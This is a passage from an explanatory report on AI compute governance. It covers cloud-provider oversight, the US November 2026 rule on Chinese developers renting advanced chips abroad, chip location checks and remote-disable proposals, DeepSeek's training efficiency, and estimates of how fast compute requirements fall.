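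A customer could run meaningless calculations to disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that classifying work by signals such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state wants to cheat. They think it might become feasible if temporary access to the code let inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like on those chips. Honest customers' work is also becoming harder to classify, because much of reinforcement learning looks like inference. The model produces many answers, and developers adjust its weights according to how well the answers score.

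Scher and Thiergart prefer to make large-scale training impractical on chips meant for inference. They suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. A long written answer is only a few kilobytes, so the slow connection can carry it. Training across many groups requires them to exchange adjustments to the model's weights, and for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set is 200 gigabytes. The method requires physical access to the data centre but not access to the customer's code. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

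Encryption further limits what the operator can see. Cloud companies have long encrypted stored files and data in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data in a protected part of the chip while it is in use, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

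### Cloud companies as regulators' intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes that governments rely on cloud companies much as they rely on banks to detect money laundering. The companies would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would identify large customers and log how much compute each one used. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims about their work. As enforcers, they would limit or close the accounts of customers who broke the rules.

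Record keeping and enforcement are the most practical of these jobs. Verification is much harder, and Microsoft found it difficult even for data stored on its own servers.

The United States had begun working on record keeping before the proposal appeared. Bernabei and colleagues describe how President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for know-your-customer checks at cloud companies, partly to find out whether foreigners were training AI models in American data centres. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

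The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation also set back the wider scheme by ending the order's requirement that developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Cloud companies could have helped to check compliance with that kind of rule. End-user checks appear again in a US rule of November 2026, which is part of the dispute over Chinese developers who rent American chips abroad.

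Privacy is one objection to such schemes. Bernabei and colleagues suggest collecting only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, without accessing the training data. But they also mention snapshots of a model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets and reveal far more than an identity check or a count of chip-hours.

If cloud companies had to verify customers' work, Google and Microsoft would have a reason to ask rival developers for commercially useful details. The paperwork would also burden small cloud companies more than large ones. A government could limit what Google and Microsoft learn about rivals by having customers report technical details directly to a regulator, with the cloud company confirming only the number of chips and hours.

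Customers can also move to foreign providers if checks apply only to American cloud companies. Those with something to hide have a reason to leave, and honest customers who dislike the intrusion may leave too. Frontier developers have the fewest alternatives, so a rule limited to very large clusters would drive away fewer customers and still cover the training runs that most concern regulators.

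## Chinese developers renting American chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

American law has kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022, but for years it did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in other countries. Most of the rented chips were in Southeast Asia, in data centres owned by neither the US government nor the Chinese tenants. In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule that requires chip suppliers to identify their customers' customers.

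### Controls on shipping but not on renting

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export licences, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), since 17 November 2023 a seller has also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country.

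These rules covered a Chinese company that bought chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but did not mention a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese one. In that case the chips stayed in Malaysia and only data crossed the border. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

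Demand for chips moved to Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies were probably renting chips in the United States too, but they had reason to prefer other countries, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports to stop the renting. Carnegie thought BIS had not done so because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

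Another argument for still allowing the rentals was that they gave the United States some leverage. It could pressure an operator in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese developer, but had no such control over chips already in Shanghai. This leverage is limited because the developer can copy a model's weights home as soon as training ends, so losing the chips after that affects only its next model.

### How much of China's compute is rented

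The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24% of China's AI compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. China's 5% share of owned chips does not include any of this rented capacity.

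To reach its estimate, the institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity on foreign clouds. Its total was 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them on foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute thought smuggled chips, which nobody can observe directly, made up roughly another fifth. If the true number of smuggled chips were half that, the rented share would rise to about 27%, and if it were double, the share would fall to 20%. An error in the count of rented chips would change that share more.

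*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also puts the rented share at about a fifth. In April the newsletter had estimated more than a third, which gives an idea of how much these figures depend on the model used.

Rented chips matter more for training large models than their share of the total suggests. ChinaTalk found that they were in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Counting only compute that can train the most advanced models, it estimated the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is close to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

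Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A government that wanted to stop the renting would therefore need to influence only a few operators.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Renting leaves the chips where the seller sent them, unlike diversion, in which someone buys chips for a permitted user or place and then passes them on to a prohibited one. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

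According to Raj in *Explained*, the investigation began in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. The government took no public action for another 17 months, until 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a licence to obtain American exports, and BIS is likely to refuse it.

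Megaspeed said that its business was legitimate and lawful and that it complied with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Justice and Commerce departments promised to pursue any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

The case drew wide attention only in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after news of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. By then, members of Congress and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had criticised the Commerce Department for being slow, and Bessent had asked whether Nvidia knew who its customers were. The new rule on renting came out during this dispute. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

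### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both report that it took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It is an interim final rule, so it applies now, but BIS is still collecting comments and may change it.

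The rule's main part requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so dividing a cluster between connected sites does not avoid the limit.

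The supplier must also check who owns the tenants. It has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, which must cover indirect ownership and control so that a Chinese company cannot qualify by renting through a subsidiary. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies to a tenant from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

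The duties continue after delivery. If an operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This also applies to American companies' data centres abroad. Operators already serving such tenants have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will judge each application individually, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule names no factors for it to weigh. Decisions could therefore vary widely depending on how strict the official is.

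The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with a headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. These reports must include the final destination, the number of chips and their performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight mention another licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

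The limit on Chinese tenants exempts compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as a video app does when it chooses the next clip. A Chinese company may therefore rent thousands of Nvidia chips to recommend videos, but if it uses them to train a model that generates videos, its landlord's supplier needs a licence. The exemption brings the US government closer than a plain ban would to deciding which kinds of AI system may run on chips abroad.

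The exemption will be hard to police because operators usually can't see which model a tenant is running. It could also be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs huge recommender systems and trains generative models, and the same chips can do both.

The rule also formally ends an earlier attempt to control chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and put controls on the weights of some advanced models. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the framework's withdrawal, but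 BIS did not remove the text from the regulations until this rule. The United States no longer has specific export controls on model weights.

### How much compute fits under the limit

Total processing performance is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it rates 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. The rule applies above 12 million units, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering it. Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B300 rates 54,000 units, so a data centre can rent out only 222 of them.

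DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model took about 2.79 million chip-hours. With 757 chips running all day, that would take

2,790,000 ÷ (757 × 24) ≈ 154 days.

This comparison is rough because DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. But it suggests that a developer willing to spend about five months could train a model like V3 without either the chip supplier or the company renting out the chips needing a licence under this part of the rule.

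The limit is much more restrictive for models that need more compute. Training GPT-4 took the equivalent of 20,000 H100s running for 39 days, and 757 chips would need almost three years to do the same work. The limit also makes it hard to serve a model to many users. If one copy of a model needs 36 chips, 757 chips can run 21 copies, which is enough for a business with a modest number of customers but not for one of China's popular chatbots.

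The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import up to 26.9 million units a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. The new limit is less than half as high and applies to access rather than purchases. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers were renting 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly 1,600 times the new limit. The rule should therefore cover almost all of the large clusters they rent abroad.

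### Why an operator in Malaysia would comply

The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips in Johor because of the American technology used to design or make them, although it owns neither the chips nor the buildings. TSMC made most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a company from Malaysia or Singapore may have paid for them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the foreign direct product rule, under which US export law can cover an object made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if its design, design software or manufacturing equipment came from the United States. BIS applies a version of this rule to advanced AI chips everywhere, and a chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

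Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, said Megaspeed's listing would achieve almost nothing because BIS had left out a designation that extends the Entity List to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says the worldwide rule on AI chips already covers Nvidia's best products wherever TSMC makes them. The omission should therefore matter mainly for weaker chips.

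The United States can't disconnect a tenant in Johor, but it can give the data centre's operator a strong reason to do so. A legal claim would not by itself make an operator on another continent cut off a paying tenant, but future chip supply gives the United States more leverage. An operator that defies BIS risks losing its next delivery of Nvidia chips, and a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon have trouble attracting customers. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and more licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

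Malaysia quickly accepted the rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister told data centres to comply. The trade ministry also had operators told not to serve the seven blacklisted companies. Malaysia had investment at stake. According to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was the country's largest foreign investor, ahead of China and Singapore.

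The US hold over foreign data centers would weaken if their operators could buy equally good chips elsewhere. They currently can't, because China's chip makers don't produce enough even for China. The hold would also weaken if an American court found that BIS had exceeded its authority. The law firm WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over access through cloud services. The bill has not become law, but BIS now claims much of that power anyway.

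BIS also maintains that some renting was already illegal. It now reads the 2023 rule as covering any shipment to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute, and it invites violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on its earlier advice have reason to feel misled, but they may settle or comply rather than fight because they need BIS's approval for future shipments.

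### Controlling a chip after the sale

The November rule relies on sellers and operators to collect accurate information about customers. Some American lawmakers want the chips to provide some of that information. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip in southern China, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Singapore, so a faster reply would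 show that the chip was closer. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion may have delayed it. The method also fails if someone extracts the key from the chip.

Location checks could help against diversion, but they would do almost nothing about renting, because a chip that Alibaba rents in Johor is where its owner said it would be. To detect the tenant, a government would need customer records or hardware that reports on the computation being run.

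Other proposals would let a seller or government disable a chip. In one design, the chip slows down or stops unless it receives a new digital licence every few weeks. At present the United States can withhold the next shipment but has to rely on operators to cut off chips that are already running. With expiring licences, it could slow or stop chips that companies had already bought and installed, without the operators' cooperation.

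Buyers' governments have reason to object to chips that can be disabled remotely. A hospital or ministry that depended on them could operate only as long as a foreign government allowed it, and the buyer could not appeal to its own courts. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any means of disabling them remotely, and argued that adding one would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

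Supporters of an off switch can reply that buyers would know the conditions in advance and could choose another supplier. That reply is weak while one company dominates the market, and if good alternatives existed, the off switch would drive customers to them. The objection to an off switch is weaker against location checks, which give a foreign government information but no power to stop anything. But they still reveal where a country keeps important equipment, and a buyer may reasonably suspect that the reporting hardware could later be given other functions.

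### The argument that controls backfire

Nvidia has long argued that export controls harm the United States by handing China's market to Chinese chip makers, who use the revenue to catch up. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but there is evidence for the part about market share. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites analysts at Bernstein who thought Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

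China's own import policy is another reason for this shift. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing licence applications for H200 sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). China then in effect blocked imports of the chip to encourage companies to use domestic ones. The Institute for Progress expects China to keep protecting its chip makers whatever the United States does. It also argues that these chip makers can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's compute rather than replace domestic chips.

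Production figures support the institute for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. The United States has restricted this memory since December 2024. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

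Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, while Huawei's chips continue to trail Nvidia's by three to four years. Nvidia may therefore be right that the controls strengthen its Chinese competitors, but they seem unlikely to catch up before 2030. Stronger competitors already hurt Nvidia but would affect the US government only later.

### Barred chips and the first effects of the rule

Critics of the controls also point out that Chinese developers have used chips they could not lawfully buy. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. The finding does not prove smuggling, because they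 may have rented the chips. Renting them before November 2026 may not have broken any rule as companies then understood it.

Leaks on this scale make the controls less effective but do not show that they are useless. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive unpredictably and come without the manufacturer's support. Large buyers also kept asking for permission. A House disclosure on 19 November revealed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS had returned the applications without a decision. Those H200s would have provided roughly as much compute as all the chips Chinese companies were renting. The two companies would hardly have applied if they could have smuggled in as many chips.

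The rule's effects are harder to judge after only a few weeks. ChinaTalk's model estimates how much later China's large clusters will reach a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. Every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule removes adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so removing half would delay the clusters by five to six months. The result depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants and how much compute still reaches Chinese developers through intermediaries. The rule also does not, for now, cover renting inside the United States.

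Delayed access to compute does not lead directly to worse models. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. One reason it gives is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up, but a developer still needs chips to serve the finished model to millions of people.

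Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had capacity to spare. If the rule were working, one would expect chips to sit idle while developers wanted them.

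The rule did not cause all of this. Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concerns. American developers have also made distillation harder, so if the gap between Chinese and American models widens, the chip rule may not be the cause.

The largest Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips and will have first access to the best domestic ones. Hindustan Times expects smaller developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu to suffer more, because they are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. DeepSeek is already rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

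## DeepSeek and the effect of more efficient training

Export controls constrain a developer less if it can get the same result from fewer chips. DeepSeek is the best-known example. In December 2024 it published V3, an open-weight model, and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. After it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, American AI shares fell and investors questioned the growing spending on data centres (Liu, 2026, *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*). DeepSeek's own accounts support a narrower conclusion than many people drew at the time.

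### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training on text and 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took another 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of all 2.788 million chip-hours at $5.576 million.

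The model's design gives a separate estimate of the FLOP. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. V3 uses 37 billion weights on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

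Calculating from the chip-hours gives nearly the same total. An H800 has the same rated speed as an H100, so 2.788 million hours at 30% of 990 trillion FLOP a second come to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, and the run took about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4.

### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Using all 671 billion of its weights on every token would have taken 18 times as much compute for the same text. That figure overstates the saving, because a conventional model of equal quality would need fewer weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at about twofold.

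If the router sends most tokens to a few popular experts, the chips that hold the others are underused. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it slightly lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

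DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Chips can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and the numbers take up half the memory. Nobody had shown before that this worked for such a large model.

The H800's slow connections are especially a problem for mixture-of-experts models, because the experts that process a token may be on several machines. DeepSeek wrote software that lets a chip work on one batch of data while another is being sent over the network, so the chips spent almost no time waiting. Export rules had kept the faster H100 out of China, but this software made up for much of the difference in speed.

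V3 also stores a compressed record of the text it has already read, which mainly makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained it to predict several tokens ahead, which improved its test scores.

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of FLOP needed for training, while 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling reduce the chip-hours needed to do the same number of FLOP. Both kinds of saving help a developer who is short of chips, but only the first lowers the total under a law that counts FLOP.

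### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries. Post-training appears to have cost only $10,000, partly because DeepSeek already had a reasoning model from its R1 series and used it to train V3. The figure doesn't include the cost of training that reasoning model.

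These omissions are probably larger than the figure itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Developer | Research compute in about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
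| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, it spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute for V3, including the final run. DeepSeek has not published the real number.

The same split explains why a follower should need less compute than a pioneer. The pioneer spends compute on every idea that fails. A follower can read the published papers, study how the finished model behaves, or stop exploring alternatives once it knows that something is possible. A developer that could copy OpenAI's 2024 models without running any experiments would have needed about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

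Real followers seem to save much less than that. Z.ai spent nearly as large a share on exploration as OpenAI did. MiniMax fits the theory better, but the share it spent on final training runs drops to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to estimate very roughly. That figure is too low, because the total still includes research on video. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. The argument seems right in principle, but nobody has yet measured how much followers save.

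### DeepSeek since V3

DeepSeek has not used its efficiency to get by on less compute. By December 2025 it had released V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) described as performing at the level of GPT-5. A preview of V4 followed in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. The formula used above gives

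6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

almost three times as much as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model matched leading closed models on many tests of reasoning.

V4 runs on Huawei's chips, and one analyst told Liu that this could give it a bigger impact than R1, since developers could build and run AI without relying solely on Nvidia. But running a model on a chip is much easier than training it there. Qu reports in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that DeepSeek said it had tested one of V4's main efficiency techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. This does not establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, and Chinese developers have reportedly used barred Nvidia chips for other models.

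Serving users was the harder problem. At the launch, DeepSeek said a shortage of compute severely limited access to V4-Pro, and it expected to cut the price once clusters of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips arrived later in the year. Bloomberg reported this in an article carried by Investor.bg as *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*. DeepSeek was also seeking outside investors for the first time and hoped to raise at least $300 million. V4-Pro left its preview stage in August. The newest models on the release list DeepSeek published in November are two versions of V4.1-Flash, from the smaller and cheaper line.

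### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose that a model's capability depends on training FLOP multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency grows g-fold each year. If a capability needs C FLOP today, then after t years it needs

C / gᵗ.

If g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a ninth in two years. A capability that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like GPT-4's, would then take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3.

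The leading developer benefits from the same methods. If its training compute also grows fourfold a year, after two years it has 16 times as much, and the new methods make each FLOP nine times as effective. Its next model is then equivalent to one trained with the old methods on 16 × 9 = 144 times the original compute. A small developer can now build what the leader built two years ago, but the leader has moved much further ahead.

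The formula also shows how long a refusal of compute can last. Once C/gᵗ has fallen to U, the compute still available elsewhere, the refused developer can build the system. That takes

t = ln(C/U) / ln(g)

years. If the developer has a hundredth of the required compute and g is 3, that is 4.2 years. If its own supply of chips also doubles every year, the wait shrinks to 2.6 years. Everything depends on g, and researchers disagree about it enormously.

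### Estimates of the rate

To measure g, researchers need to know how capable each model is and how much compute its training took. Developers often keep the second figure secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the second problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale and placing 179 models on it. They then assumed that

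capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b,

where k is what extra compute adds and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a recipe and differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

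The result is uncertain because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Ho and his colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. When they tracked the models that used the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

A simpler approach is to find the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability and measure how quickly that minimum shrinks. With so few models, this can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies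 this approach across many levels of capability. The 60× is a weighted average, and the median is 16×.

Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. The author, Anson Ho, added that his estimate might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get 2.5. He gave most weight to inference, where the compute needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions had fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

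The last column of this table applies each estimate to a capability that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Estimate | g | Range | FLOP needed two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Not given | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 1–50 | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2–200 around an overall guess of 20 | 7.8 × 10²² |

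DeepSeek's V3 provides a rough check on these ranges. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the compute to train. It was also the better model, since SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores it almost level with GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor. This implies that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell by a factor of at least 2.7 a year. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but it makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

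Some of the disagreement is about what counts as efficiency. Gundlach and his colleagues left improvements in data out of their total, but Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gain. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a model almost six years older, and their designs don't differ enough to explain that. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. The highest estimates also include models trained on the output of stronger ones, but leave out the compute used to train those stronger models.

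The high estimates of g may be the relevant ones for someone trying to deny compute to a rival, because it makes no difference to them whether the rival catches up by invention or by copying. A developer with a hundredth of the required compute would have to wait five years if the requirement falls by a factor of 2.5 each year (g = 2.5), but only two if it falls by a factor of 10.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

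*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone.

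Their model includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods. If a developer spends i on compute, the hardware provides f_h(i) FLOP, and the methods turn those into performance f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time. As long as everyone has the same hardware and methods, and more compute gives better results, whoever spends the most stays ahead. In practice, the leaders also increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap.

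There are exceptions. The leader's advantage disappears once performance on a task reaches its ceiling, as happened long ago with reading handwritten digits. In direct competition, such as trading, even a small lead may be very valuable. A leader can also publish its weights, which immediately gives everyone the capability, whatever compute they have.

The access effect weakens control of compute by limiting how long anyone can keep a particular capability from others, but the performance effect strengthens it, because whoever owns or rents the largest clusters will usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and his colleagues therefore want governments to concentrate on the largest developers and to use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare defences. They admit that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that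 even a better model wouldn't help defenders enough, in which case the delay would only postpone the problem.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The access effect may be weaker for small developers than the formula suggests. Gundlach and his colleagues took a small modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time to see how much compute each had saved. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested gave a gain of 7.9 times over an LSTM, a design from before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

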